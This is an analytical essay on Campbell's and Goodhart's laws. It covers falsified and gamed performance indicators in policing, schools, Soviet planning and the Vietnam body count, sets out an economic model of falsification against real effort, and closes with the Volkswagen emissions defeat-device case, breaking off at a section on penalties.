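# Falsified indicators in human institutions: Campbell's law, the economics of misreporting, and what they suggest about AI systems

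## Campbell's law and the ways a measurement can be corrupted

Governments, companies and schools judge much of their work by indicators, which are numbers such as a crime rate or an average test score. An indicator should track an outcome, such as the actual amount of crime or what pupils actually know. Usually a principal sets the target and rewards results, while an agent does the work and gains or loses depending on the indicator. A police chief, for example, is both the agent of the mayor who appointed him and the principal of his precinct commanders.

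Indicators tend to become less reliable once something important depends on them. A police department under pressure to solve a larger share of burglaries can catch more burglars or stop recording the burglaries it has no hope of solving, and either will raise the reported share. The best-known statement of the problem is Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell set out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a long paper on evaluation research, the then young field of finding out whether social programmes work. Most of the paper deals with statistics and the design of experiments, and the law takes up a few pages near the end, under the heading "Corrupting Effect of Quantitative Indicators".

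### Two laws in one sentence

Campbell's law contains two claims, though later writers usually quote it as a single law. Campbell wrote of "pessimistic laws (at least for the U.S. scene)". The first claim is that the more heavily people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", so the number stops being a good guide to the outcome. The second is that this use also makes the indicator more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, policing or teaching gets worse because people do it with the number in mind.

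Damage to the indicator and damage to the work can occur separately. A clerk who adds ten to the monthly total makes the indicator wrong without changing the work. A factory manager who makes only the heaviest goods because his target is in tonnes may report his tonnage accurately while his customers go without the things they need.

### The evidence

Campbell took his evidence seriously but described it, fairly, as "predominantly anecdotal". He began by comparing voting and census figures from Chicago. The vote was protected by elaborate precautions, while the census had few, and anyone could have evaded them. Yet people in the region distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census, even though it missed many young black men. Campbell thought they were right, and he attributed the difference to how the figures were used. Votes had always affected jobs, money and power, whereas until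 recently hardly anyone had based a political decision on the census. For decades politicians had neglected even their constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts after each count.

This comparison is of reputations and doesn't estimate the error in either set of figures. It does suggest that heavy safeguards are poor evidence that a figure hasn't been falsified, since people add safeguards where there has been cheating. Campbell's 1971 talk *Methods for the Experimenting Society* describes the safeguards of American voting as responses to abuse. The secret ballot protects against retaliation, registration lists and signed records against people voting twice, and watchers from rival parties against ballots being swapped. In his account, these safeguards failed when nobody removed the dead from the lists, or when all the watchers actually belonged to the same party machine.

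His police example comes from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who studied departments under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. The simple evasion was to leave a citizen's complaint unrecorded, or to hold it back until somebody had solved the crime. This is hard to check, as Campbell noted, because no independent record of the complaint exists. A more elaborate evasion ran through plea bargaining, in which prosecutor and court agree a charge and a punishment with a prisoner in return for a guilty plea. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other, unsolved burglaries. Each confession improved the clearance rate, and the police repaid the favour. Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed the crimes he confessed to. If so, both laws were at work together: the rate was false, justice rewarded the man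 who admitted to most, and nobody went on looking for whoever had done the other burglaries. (Campbell also mentions crime figures that improved because police downgraded offences to less serious ones.)

In Texarkana, a town on the border between Texas and Arkansas, schools hired private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind. The contractors used teaching machines and individual lessons, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. They were found to be teaching the answers to particular questions in the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test and that they had delivered it, but most people still found the practice scandalous. Campbell drew a narrower conclusion than some who cite him. He thought that achievement tests might well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose that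 value when the score becomes the goal of teaching.

Campbell also uses the Soviet nail factory, now a stock joke about planning. The money value, weight and number of goods had all been useful summaries of a factory's output before planners turned them into targets. When the target was value, factories tooled up for a single product and kept making it to avoid the interruption of retooling. A target in weight favoured the largest nails, and a target in numbers the smallest. Campbell relied on two Western reviews of a large Soviet literature and used the nails to illustrate it, without naming a plant. His example doesn't involve lying about output, though that also happened in the Soviet Union.

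In the Vietnam case, unlike the others, the indicator began as a reform. Early estimates of enemy casualties, from both the South Vietnamese and the American military, were impossible to verify and too large to believe. Officials therefore introduced the "body count", which covered only the dead whom the enemy had left on the battlefield. It would understate the total, but someone could check it. Commanders then began to use the count to rate individual battalions, and having bodies to count became a military goal alongside, or instead of, holding territory. In a guerrilla war, where fighters could be of either sex and many ages, it was easy to be vague about who counted as the enemy. Campbell explained the massacre at My Lai this way, with Lieutenant Calley "getting bodies to count" for the weekly report. He cites no study for this, the boldest causal claim among these cases. His account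 better supports a narrower point, that making a figure easier to verify is no protection if people can produce the thing counted by doing harm.

Campbell's law says that the more an indicator is used, the more it is corrupted, but only the Chicago comparison sets a heavily used number beside a lightly used one. Campbell picked the other cases because they were instances of trouble. His own paper also includes a case that fits the law poorly. He names the American cost-of-living index as a figure that already served as a recognised tool of political decision, and a few pages later as one that seems "relatively immune to distortion". In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), he had already observed that the cost-of-living and unemployment indices had embarrassed the administrations that published them. So heavy use does not corrupt every indicator. The cost-of-living index probably resists distortion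 because the statisticians who compile it are not the people whom voters judge by it, but Campbell left the question open and asked others to study it.

### Remedies, and Ridgway's doubt

One of Campbell's remedies was to ask researchers to study institutions whose figures had not been corrupted, and how corruption had been discovered elsewhere, and to use what they learned in designing new systems. An outside evaluator had uncovered the Texarkana affair, and the teachers' union acted as watchdog in a later contracting experiment in Seattle. Neither the evaluator nor the union had a stake in the contractors' scores.

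Campbell did not think outside evaluators were enough. American agencies that took evaluation seriously already kept it separate from the running of programmes, but he judged that this policy was not working, because outside evaluators often lacked close knowledge of what had happened and they fought with programme staff. He proposed that programmes also evaluate themselves, with external checks on their records like those auditors make in accounting. Large evaluations could go to two contractors with the same brief, so that the results could be checked against each other. In his 1971 talk he put the extra cost of this duplication at 25 to 50 per cent of the budget; five years later he thought that for the biggest studies it would have been slight.

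Another proposal was that evaluators should refuse to judge individual administrators and judge only policies, because people whose careers are at stake can sabotage the measurement and will try to. This would remove much of the motive to cheat, but principals could no longer use the indicator to decide whom to promote, pay or dismiss, which is why many of them want one.

Campbell's last suggestion was to use several indicators at once and to treat all of them as imperfect. He noted that V. F. Ridgway, in a 1956 article on the harmful effects of performance measures, had doubted that this would help. *Dysfunctional consequences of performance measurements*, by the accounting scholar James R. Martin, summarizes Ridgway's argument. Single measures produced familiar distortions. When investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, they picked quick and easy ones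 as the month ran out and let urgent, difficult ones wait. Peter Drucker and others had recommended using many measures together, and Drucker listed eight for a business, from profitability to public responsibility. Ridgway objected that somebody must still decide whether a gain on one measure is worth a loss on another. Without agreed weights, that decision falls to the agent being measured, who can relieve the pressure on one measure by putting less effort into the others.

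A composite score, in which the principal sets the weights and adds up the results, partly closes off that escape. Ridgway's example, from the United States Air Force, was accompanied by lower morale, antagonism between crews and distorted communication. He also argued that a measure changes behaviour even when managers introduce it only for information, because people take it to define what matters in the job. According to *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, another summary of the article, later writers have quoted this point most.

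Ridgway and Campbell had partly different concerns. Ridgway worried about how people divide their effort, and adding indicators does little to stop them from neglecting whatever nobody measures. Campbell favoured using several indicators because their faults differ, so comparing them may expose a falsified one. In an example from his 1969 article, recorded thefts of under $50 rose sharply when Orlando Wilson took over and reorganised the Chicago police, while recorded homicides barely changed. Wilson had predicted the rise in recorded thefts because he was also reforming the way the police kept records. Campbell read the rise as the end of a long period of under-recording, because homicides had stayed steady and the theft figures from earlier years were suspiciously flat. Without those comparisons, the rise would look like a crime wave.

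### Goodhart's law

Many readers will know this idea as Goodhart's law. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that a stable pattern in the statistics usually breaks down when the authorities start using it to control something. In his later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018, as reposted on a central banking blog), he calls this "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the wording that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it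 ceases to be a good measure."

Nobody has to cheat for Goodhart's law to hold. The money figures could be completely accurate and still lose their connection with inflation, because banks and borrowers had changed what they did. Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, roughly, that Campbell was looking at people who exploit a metric, while Goodhart was looking at an inference that fails when the rules change. Goodhart also made a point missing from Campbell's sentence, that authorities often want to show they have met the targets they set, and may let manipulation pass when they notice it so that they can claim success. A principal of that kind, who answers to someone further up, can't be relied on to oppose false numbers.

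There is a small dispute over whether Campbell or Goodhart came first. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists Goodhart's paper in a 1976 volume from its July 1975 conference, and Campbell's best-known text is dated December 1976, which seems to favour Goodhart. But a footnote in Campbell's text mentions a version he gave in Hungary in May 1974, and he had already set out the substance of his law in his 1969 article. He warned there that indicators would tend to replace the underlying problems as the goal of social action, and that once governments used them in public, politically motivated changes in record-keeping would follow. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence", and Manheim's later paper treats the two as independent discoveries, with Campbell's the earlier. That seems right, but Ridgway preceded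 both men, and he drew on Soviet investigators who had concluded by 1940 that no single measure of a firm's success was adequate.

### Falsification, gaming and honest error

Campbell used "corruption" for several problems that call for different treatment. One is falsification, which means making an indicator untrue by interfering with the instrument, the record, the classification or the report. For example, a survey interviewer might stay at home and invent his interviews. Campbell wrote in 1971 that polling firms guarded against this by contacting a sample of the supposed respondents. The check worked less well when an interviewer held the interviews but slanted what he wrote down, because few people can remember weeks later exactly what they said.

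Gaming means raising a truthfully recorded indicator in ways that do not serve its purpose. One government employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, a tactic known as "creaming". Every recorded placement was real, so an auditor checking the files would have found no false entries.

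A measurement can be wrong even when no one has a motive to falsify it. After a record number of road deaths in 1955, Connecticut cracked down on speeding. Suppose that officials there judged the result by deaths per mile driven, and estimated the miles from the fuel that drivers used and a fixed figure for miles per gallon. Because slower cars go further on a gallon, the estimate of miles driven would be too low and the death rate too high, as Campbell pointed out, so the crackdown would look less effective than it was. An error that makes the officials look worse is a fair sign that it was honest, although honest errors can also make them look better.

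Texarkana is a borderline case, but on balance it belongs with falsification. It looks like gaming because the children gave the right answers themselves and nobody altered their marks, which was roughly the contractors' defence. But a test uses a small sample of questions to measure knowledge of a whole subject. Once pupils have learned the answers to the sample, their score carries no information about the rest, so the contractors had disabled the test as a measuring instrument. Tutoring on similar questions from other tests is harder to classify, and Campbell reported that people were still arguing about whether it was acceptable.

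### The measuring chain

Information about an outcome passes through an instrument, a raw record, a classification and a report before it reaches a principal. In a burglary, the outcome is the break-in. The instrument is the householder's complaint and the officer who hears it; in other fields it may be an examination paper or a gas sensor. The officer's written entry is the raw record. Someone then classifies it as a burglary or something less serious, and as solved or unsolved. Finally, the department counts the entries in each class and publishes a rate, which is the report.

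People can corrupt a measurement at any step after the outcome. The Texarkana contractors spoiled an instrument. Police who kept complaints out of the book falsified the raw record, as did the interviewer who invented respondents. A false confession put a burglary in the wrong category. At the last step, Campbell foresaw that the analyst of an anonymous postal survey could easily replace some of the returned forms. Gaming happens earlier, between the outcome and the instrument. The employment office changed which people came to be counted, and the later steps were sound.

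Campbell observed that some measures are easier to corrupt than others. Wilson's homicide figures are an example of a measure that is harder to corrupt. A patrolman can leave a stolen bicycle out of his reports, but a homicide is likely to leave traces in records that he does not keep.

An agent who wants a better score can improve the outcome, or can leave the outcome as it is and distort a later link in the chain. The published figure may be the same either way, but only a better outcome gives the principal what he is paying for. A distorted link can leave him worse off than having no indicator, because he rewards the wrong people and stops looking for problems. He also can't treat every sudden change as a sign of fraud, since recorded thefts under Wilson rose when record-keeping became more honest. The principal can't tell from the report alone which link changed. The agent usually can,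 and also knows that leaving a complaint out of the book is far quicker than catching burglars, which takes detectives and months of work.

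## How an agent chooses between real improvement and falsification

Even when falsifying a number is the quickest way to raise it, an agent has to consider the chance of being caught. A police squad under orders to raise its clearance rate has to weigh the overtime that real detective work takes against the trouble of arranging false confessions and the risk of punishment for them. The small model below compares these options. It is an illustration built from standard parts of economics, with arbitrary numbers. It can show which way a change in pay or punishment pushes the agent, but not how strong the push would be in a real police force.

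Suppose the squad can add e points to its clearance rate by solving more burglaries, and f points by getting prisoners to confess to burglaries they didn't commit. Here e is real improvement and f is falsification. The police chief sees only the indicator, which rises by e + f.

The squad's cost of real improvement is c·e²/2, where c is larger if the squad is less able or the job is harder. Because e is squared, each further point takes more work than the one before, as it would if detectives solved the easy burglaries first. A small increase in e adds c·e per point to the cost, which is the slope of the cost curve. The cost of falsification, in time and trouble, is k·f²/2, where k is larger if good controls make the records harder to corrupt. A small increase in f adds k·f per point. *Optimal Contracts with Performance Manipulation*, a theoretical paper about managers who can inflate their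 company's reported earnings, also assumes one quadratic cost for effort and another for manipulation. The first depends on the manager's ability and the second on how well the company's governance deters manipulation.

### The expected penalty

The squad also risks punishment. If p is the chance that someone discovers a falsified point and φ (the Greek letter phi) is the punishment for it, the expected penalty is pφ per point. The squad's total cost is then

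c·e²/2 + k·f²/2 + pφ·f

The idea of an expected penalty comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, and it extends easily to a sergeant who falsifies a record.

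Becker showed that raising either the chance of conviction or the punishment makes an offence less attractive. Only a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, responds equally to the same percentage rise in either. The model assumes the squad is risk-neutral, so the squad treats a 40 per cent chance of losing 10 the same as a 4 per cent chance of losing 100, because both give pφ = 4. Someone who dislikes risk would fear the rare, heavy punishment more.

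People with experience of the courts often say that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In Becker's theory, this implies that offenders prefer risk. He cited early estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich, covering seven serious crimes in American states, that usually also showed a larger effect from certainty. Relying heavily on those estimates here would be a mistake.

The crime counts behind these estimates came from police records. If a state's police leave some burglaries out of their records, the state appears to have less crime and, for the same number of convictions, a higher conviction rate. Comparing it with a state whose police record burglaries honestly would make a higher chance of punishment look like a strong deterrent even if it deterred nobody.

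Becker mainly wanted to know how much enforcement a society should pay for. He added up the harm from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them, and looked for the policy with the smallest total. Because detection is expensive, the best policy usually leaves some offences undetected. If offenders are risk neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely severely. Employers have limited scope to do this because they can impose little worse than dismissal.

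### Pay for every point

Suppose that the chief pays the squad an amount b for each point on the indicator. The squad keeps

b(e + f) − c·e²/2 − k·f²/2 − pφ·f

The squad gains from more real improvement until the cost of the next point, c·e, equals the reward, b, so e = b/c. A falsified point earns the same b but costs k·f in trouble plus the expected penalty, pφ, so the squad stops falsifying when k·f + pφ = b. This gives f = (b − pφ)/k if b is larger than pφ. If b is smaller, even the first falsified point loses money and f is zero.

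If c = 2, k = 1 and pφ = 4, a squad paid 4 per point adds 2 real points and falsifies nothing. At a rate of 10, it adds 5 real points and 6 false ones. The indicator rises from 2 to 11, but only 3 of the 9 extra points are real, and the chief's bill rises from 8 to 110. Because the higher rate increases both real and false points, a chief who compared squads on different rates would find that those with higher figures did solve more burglaries. A positive correlation between indicator and outcome is therefore weak evidence that the figures are free of falsification.

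Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied what happens when a principal pays for one thing but wants another. Earlier theory had mostly explained weak incentives by risk, because workers dislike pay that varies with luck and employers have to compensate them for it. Baker showed that when the performance measure differs from the principal's objective, incentives will generally fall short of the ideal even if the agent is risk neutral, and that the size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective. His applications include gaming and sales commissions based on revenue. In the squad's case, the chief pays for e + f but wants only e, so any rate of pay that rewards detective work also rewards any false points the squad can add.

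The condition for falsifying, b > pφ, closely resembles one in the theory of tax evasion. In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modelled a taxpayer who decides how much of his income to declare, knowing the tax rate, the chance of an investigation and the penalty. They showed that he will hide some income whenever the tax he saves on each hidden pound exceeds the expected penalty on it. A higher chance of detection or a heavier penalty makes him declare more. A higher tax rate could move his declaration either way, because hiding income saves him more, but he is also poorer and may be less willing to gamble.

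*An Evasive Topic*, a later review of work on the hidden economy, starts from their treatment of evasion as a choice under uncertainty. Their model has no equivalent of k, so hiding the last pound takes no more trouble than hiding the first. The taxpayer stops short of hiding everything because he dislikes risk. The squad doesn't mind risk, so it holds back only because each further false point takes more trouble than the last. If every false point took the same small amount of trouble, the squad would falsify without limit as soon as the pay for each point outweighed that trouble and the expected penalty.

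*Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (2021) finds that the best contract always prevents manipulation when each unit of it costs the agent the same, but sometimes tolerates it when each further unit costs more than the last. Either case could be realistic. False confessions probably get harder to arrange as their number grows, since each needs a willing prisoner and a plausible burglary, but typing a large number into a spreadsheet is no more work than typing a small one.

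### Targets that pay all or nothing

Now suppose the chief sets a threshold target, T. The squad gets a bonus if e + f reaches T and nothing if it narrowly misses. Points beyond T earn nothing, so a squad that wants the bonus will look for the cheapest way to reach T exactly. Whatever it doesn't falsify it must really achieve, which means that e = T − f. Its total cost is then

c(T − f)²/2 + k·f²/2 + pφ·f

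Falsifying slightly more saves c(T − f) per point in real work, and adds k·f in trouble and pφ in expected penalty. The cheapest mix is where the saving equals the added cost:

c(T − f) = k·f + pφ

Moving the terms in f to one side gives (c + k)f = cT − pφ. So

f = (cT − pφ)/(c + k)

e = T − f = (kT + pφ)/(c + k)

A squad begins to falsify once cT exceeds pφ. cT is the burden of the last point when the squad does all the work honestly, and pφ is the burden of the first false point, because the effort of falsifying starts at zero. The results for four targets, with the same numbers as before, are below.

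| Target T | Real improvement e | Falsification f | Total cost of cheapest mix | Total cost if honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 19 | 25 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 40 | 64 |
| 10 | 4.67 | 5.33 | 57.33 | 100 |

At a target of 2, the last honest point costs 4, the same as the first false one would, and the squad falsifies nothing. Above that, the squad meets two thirds of every point the chief adds to the target by falsifying. At a target of 10, the total cost is 57.33: 21.78 for real work, 14.22 for the falsifying itself and 21.33 in expected penalties.

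An honest squad would lose 20 by reaching 10 for a bonus of 80, so it wouldn't try. A squad willing to falsify would gain 22.67. Only squads that falsify will earn a bonus set anywhere between 57.33 and 100, and the chief may then take their success as proof that the target was reasonable.

Raising the bonus above 100 makes honest work worthwhile, but the squad still falsifies 5.33 points because falsifying them is easier than earning them. The size of the bonus determines whether the squad tries at all, but not how much of the result it falsifies. If the squad is paid per point instead, a higher rate leads to more falsification.

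The mix does depend on target tension, which is how far the target lies beyond what the agent can achieve honestly at reasonable cost. Because c multiplies T in the formula, the same target can lead one squad to falsify but not another. A squad with c = 0.4 would reach 10 honestly at a cost of only 20, and would have no reason to falsify.

Penalties and controls also work differently. Doubling the expected penalty to 8 cuts falsification at a target of 10 from 5.33 points to 4, and an expected penalty of 20 would end it. With the original penalty, making the records four times as hard to corrupt (k = 4) cuts falsification to 2.67 points. But no value of k ends it, because in this model the first small amount of falsification always takes almost no effort.

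Making falsification impossible could leave the chief with less real improvement. With a bonus of 80 and no way to cheat, the squad would give up, and he would lose the 4.67 points of real improvement he had been getting. To prevent this, he would need to change the target or the bonus at the same time.

In the model, every squad that goes for the bonus reports exactly 10. That produces bunching, an excess of reported values just on the rewarded side of a threshold. Honest squads would bunch too, since an eleventh point earns them nothing either. Outside the model, detectives can't control their results that precisely, so honest figures should scatter more than falsified ones. Bunching is a good reason to inspect the records, but it doesn't prove that anyone falsified them.

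### The cost of starting

The analysis so far has assumed that the first false point adds almost no burden beyond the expected penalty. In practice an agent may first have to work out a method, find an accomplice or overcome a reluctance to lie, which adds a fixed cost, F. A punishment that is the same for one false entry as for a hundred, such as dismissal, acts much like a fixed cost if the chance of discovery doesn't depend on the number of entries.

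The squad will pay F only if falsification saves more than that. Reaching the target honestly costs cT²/2. Subtracting the cost of a mix with f false points leaves a saving of

(cT − pφ)f − (c + k)f²/2

Putting in the best value of f, which is (cT − pφ)/(c + k), turns this into

(cT − pφ)²/(2(c + k))

At a target of 10, the saving is 16²/6, or 42.67, which equals 100 − 57.33. A squad that would otherwise do the work honestly will falsify only if F is below 42.67. If the bonus is 80, honest work isn't worthwhile and the squad would otherwise give up, so it will falsify only if F is below 22.67.

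A fixed cost deters small falsifications but not large ones. Suppose F is 30 and the bonus is well above 100. The squad stays honest until the target reaches about 8.7. Just above that, falsification jumps from zero to about 4.5 and real improvement drops from 8.7 to 4.2. A chief who raised the target a little each year would get honest gains for a while and then lose about half of them at once, while the reported figure kept rising smoothly.

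Fixed costs also help with a weakness of the 1972 tax model, which implies that everybody whose expected penalty is low enough will hide at least a little income. That is hard to reconcile with the existence of people who hide none. *An Evasive Topic* discusses other assumptions about taxpayers' preferences that might explain whether people evade at all. A fixed cost is a cruder explanation, and it doesn't distinguish between honest taxpayers who are afraid, scrupulous or unwilling to do the paperwork.

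### When both take the same hours

The model treats the two kinds of effort as independent, so time that officers spend arranging confessions doesn't make detective work any harder. But real officers have limited hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an agent must divide attention among several tasks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless to her if he neglects what she can't measure entirely, and an hour on either task tires him equally. Any bonus for punctuality will then lead him to put all his effort into finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract of the kind they considered pays a fixed sum with no bonus, even if the builder is risk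 neutral. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and divide it as the customer asks, so it would fail for a builder who worked on a task only if he was paid extra for it.

Their general model also allows for activities that raise the measure without helping the principal, and their example is manipulating accounting figures. In a footnote they add that if manipulation wastes resources, the best incentives balance that waste against the value of genuine work. In another they cite a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her pupils to improve her own performance rating. They use her case to illustrate how testing distorts teaching, although her offence was falsification and most of their article concerns honest people who neglect what nobody measures.

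When real work and falsification compete for time, stronger pay can increase falsification and reduce real improvement, instead of raising both. Suppose the squad could use the effort needed for one real point to produce four false ones. We keep c = 2 and pφ = 4, but replace the two separate costs with a single cost for total effort, c(e + f/4)²/2. At a rate of 5 per point, four false points earn 20 less 16 in expected penalties, or 4, while one real point earns 5. The squad works honestly and adds 2.5 points. At a rate of 6, four false points earn 8 after penalties, while one real point earns 6. The squad then puts all its effort into falsification, reports 16 points and solves no extra burglaries.

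That is an extreme case, because it lets officers switch freely between the two activities. Most real jobs probably fall between it and the original model. Empirical studies surveyed by Prendergast (1999) found that agents shifted their effort towards whatever their contracts rewarded. The theory predicts that employers will avoid explicit performance pay in complex jobs, where agents have the most room to shift their effort.

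### Timing, repetition and accomplices

The squad in the model chooses e and f together at the start, but real agents can often wait until they know how the year has gone. A squad that meant to be honest may find itself on 8 points in the last week, with no time to solve anything more. Adding two false points would mean 2 in trouble and 8 in expected penalties, but would secure the whole bonus. Economists call misconduct at this stage ex-post moral hazard, and *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* traces the study of it back at least to a 1979 model by Townsend. Threshold targets are especially vulnerable to it because an agent that narrowly misses the target loses the whole reward, and a small lie can secure it.

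The model also covers only one period. After a year in which the squad reported 10 points and achieved 4.67, an honest report of the same work would look like a collapse. The chief may also base the next target on the false 10. Once the squad has a method and an accomplice, it no longer faces the full fixed cost of starting, so a lower target may not make it report honestly again. But an inspector can still find old false records, and an agent who thinks ahead may decide not to begin.

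Finally, the squad model has a single agent who needs nobody's help or silence. Friebel and Guriev analyse a company whose top managers overstate its earnings and whose division managers may find evidence of it. In their model, a division manager is more likely to have such evidence when her own division has done badly. She threatens to expose the fraud, and the top managers pay her to keep quiet. Because she is more likely to get this money after poor results, it narrows the gap between what she earns for success and for failure, and she has less reason to work hard. This result is theoretical and doesn't establish how often companies pay such bribes. But it identifies an effect that the squad model leaves out, which is that falsification at the top can reduce real improvement among people who took no part in it.

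## Rigged instruments: vehicle emissions and air-quality monitors

The police squad in the model relied on false confessions. An agent can also interfere earlier in the measurement process, by altering the instrument or the conditions in which it works. The published figure is then misleading even if a technician honestly records every reading and an analyst adds them up correctly.

Volkswagen rigged emissions tests of the diesel cars it sold in the United States from 2009 to 2015. Officials in Xi'an, a city in north-west China, tampered with air-pollution monitors in 2016.

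### What the laboratory test measured

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of polluting gases. A manufacturer can't sell a new model in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has certified that it meets the emission limits, and California's Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own certificate. The manufacturer must submit test results with its application. In the test, the car stands on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car follows a drive cycle, a fixed schedule of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust.

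Using the same cycle for every car makes the results comparable, but because the cycle is published, manufacturers know in advance exactly what the car will have to do. The Texarkana contractors had the same advantage with their final test.

American law already addressed this problem. A car's emission controls sometimes need to be adjusted, for example to protect the engine from damage, and the manufacturer had to describe and justify every device that adjusted them. A device that weakened the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason was a "defeat device", and the EPA would not certify a car that had one. This safeguard depended largely on the manufacturer telling the truth about its design.

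The NOx limit is a threshold target. A car just under it can go on sale, and a car just over it can't.

### How the cars recognised a test

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and accepted as true the statement of facts in the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. According to the statement, engineers designing a 2.0-litre diesel for the American market in 2006 took the idea for the software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. That May, one engineer warned colleagues by email that Audi's function existed purely to beat the test cycle and that they absolutely could not use it in that form in the United States.

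The finished software recognised the standard drive cycles. If the car was following one, it ran in what the engineers called "dyno mode", with emissions below the limit. Otherwise it ran in "street mode", which made the emission controls much less effective.

In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. The engineers suspected that these cars were staying in dyno mode on ordinary roads, which the exhaust system wasn't designed to handle for long. Instead of strengthening the exhaust system, they made the software better at recognising tests. Cars now started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only when the software detected a test. The software also began to check the angle of the steering wheel, which stays still during a dynamometer test.

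A senior supervisor approved the steering-wheel check in April 2013. Volkswagen put it into new cars and added it to older ones during maintenance, telling customers and regulators that the update would improve the cars. If the engineers were right about the cause of the failures, some cars had been running with full emission controls by mistake, and the update probably made them dirtier.

The cheating method was different in Audi's larger 3.0-litre engine, which cleaned its exhaust with AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water. The software injected less AdBlue in normal driving than in a test.

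### How road measurements exposed the gap

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on real roads. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three cars with portable equipment that analysed the exhaust during driving. They used five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.

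The university confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) that two of the cars were Volkswagens. Both had also undergone the standard test at CARB's laboratory.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 0.022 g/km, below the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen using urea | 0.016 g/km, below the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
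| Third car, using urea | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain route |

The limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre, so the first Volkswagen emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. The road tests began with warm engines, which usually emit less NOx than cold ones, so cold starts do not explain the difference. In *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the EPA puts emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard.

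These results showed a large gap but did not prove that anyone had cheated. The third car also exceeded the limit on the mountain road, so hard driving could explain some of the excess. The second Volkswagen met the limit on parts of its long journey, when it was cruising on flat roads. Thompson and colleagues explicitly limited their conclusions to the three cars they had tested.

Volkswagen used this uncertainty. Its employees learned of the results around March 2014 and formed a task force to answer the regulators' questions. Supervisors chose to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, and in October 2014 employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical issues explained the difference. CARB ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. CARB made the most progress after regulators threatened to refuse certificates for the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee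 ignored the script his supervisors had approved and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

The contract for the road study was worth only about $69,000, according to slides by CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions research centre, which also said that serendipity played a major role. Regulators could have afforded such a study years earlier.

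### Why cheating looked cheaper

Stricter NOx limits took full effect with the 2007 models, just as Volkswagen was making diesel sales in America a strategic goal. According to the statement of facts, the supervisors realised they couldn't design a diesel that would meet the new limits and also attract enough American buyers. The difficulty was at least partly commercial, because every way of cutting NOx made the car more expensive or worse in some other respect.

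A NOx trap stores the gas and has to be cleared regularly by running the engine on a richer mixture, which uses extra fuel. The failures of 2012 suggest that running the emission controls fully all the time would also have required a tougher exhaust system. In the 3.0-litre cars, injecting enough AdBlue would have meant either a bigger tank and a smaller boot or more frequent garage visits. CAFEE's slides describe the general problem as meeting the emission limits while keeping down engine costs, running costs and warranty claims.

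The third car in the road study showed that a diesel could meet the limit on most routes. But it got only about 27 miles per gallon on the highway, compared with about 45 for the two Volkswagens, so Volkswagen might not have been able to meet the limit with the cars it wanted to sell.

Volkswagen seems to have been in the same position as a squad that found its bonus worth pursuing only if it cheated. Its honest options were to sell Americans a diesel that too few of them would buy or to sell them no diesel. Cheating was cheap by comparison, because Audi had already developed the basic method and copying the software into another car cost almost nothing. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries eventually sold about 585,000 cars with the software in the United States.

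The supervisors also seem to have thought discovery was unlikely. Regulators relied on a published test that the software could recognise. When junior engineers objected in 2006, a supervisor decided to continue and told them, in substance, not to get caught, so he evidently knew that discovery would have serious consequences.

In April 2014 the task force gave a supervisor a presentation on the fines regulators could charge for each vehicle. By then Volkswagen had been selling the cars for more than five years. Each sale had increased the fines it could face if it confessed, which may help explain why the supervisors kept lying after the road study.

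### The penalties

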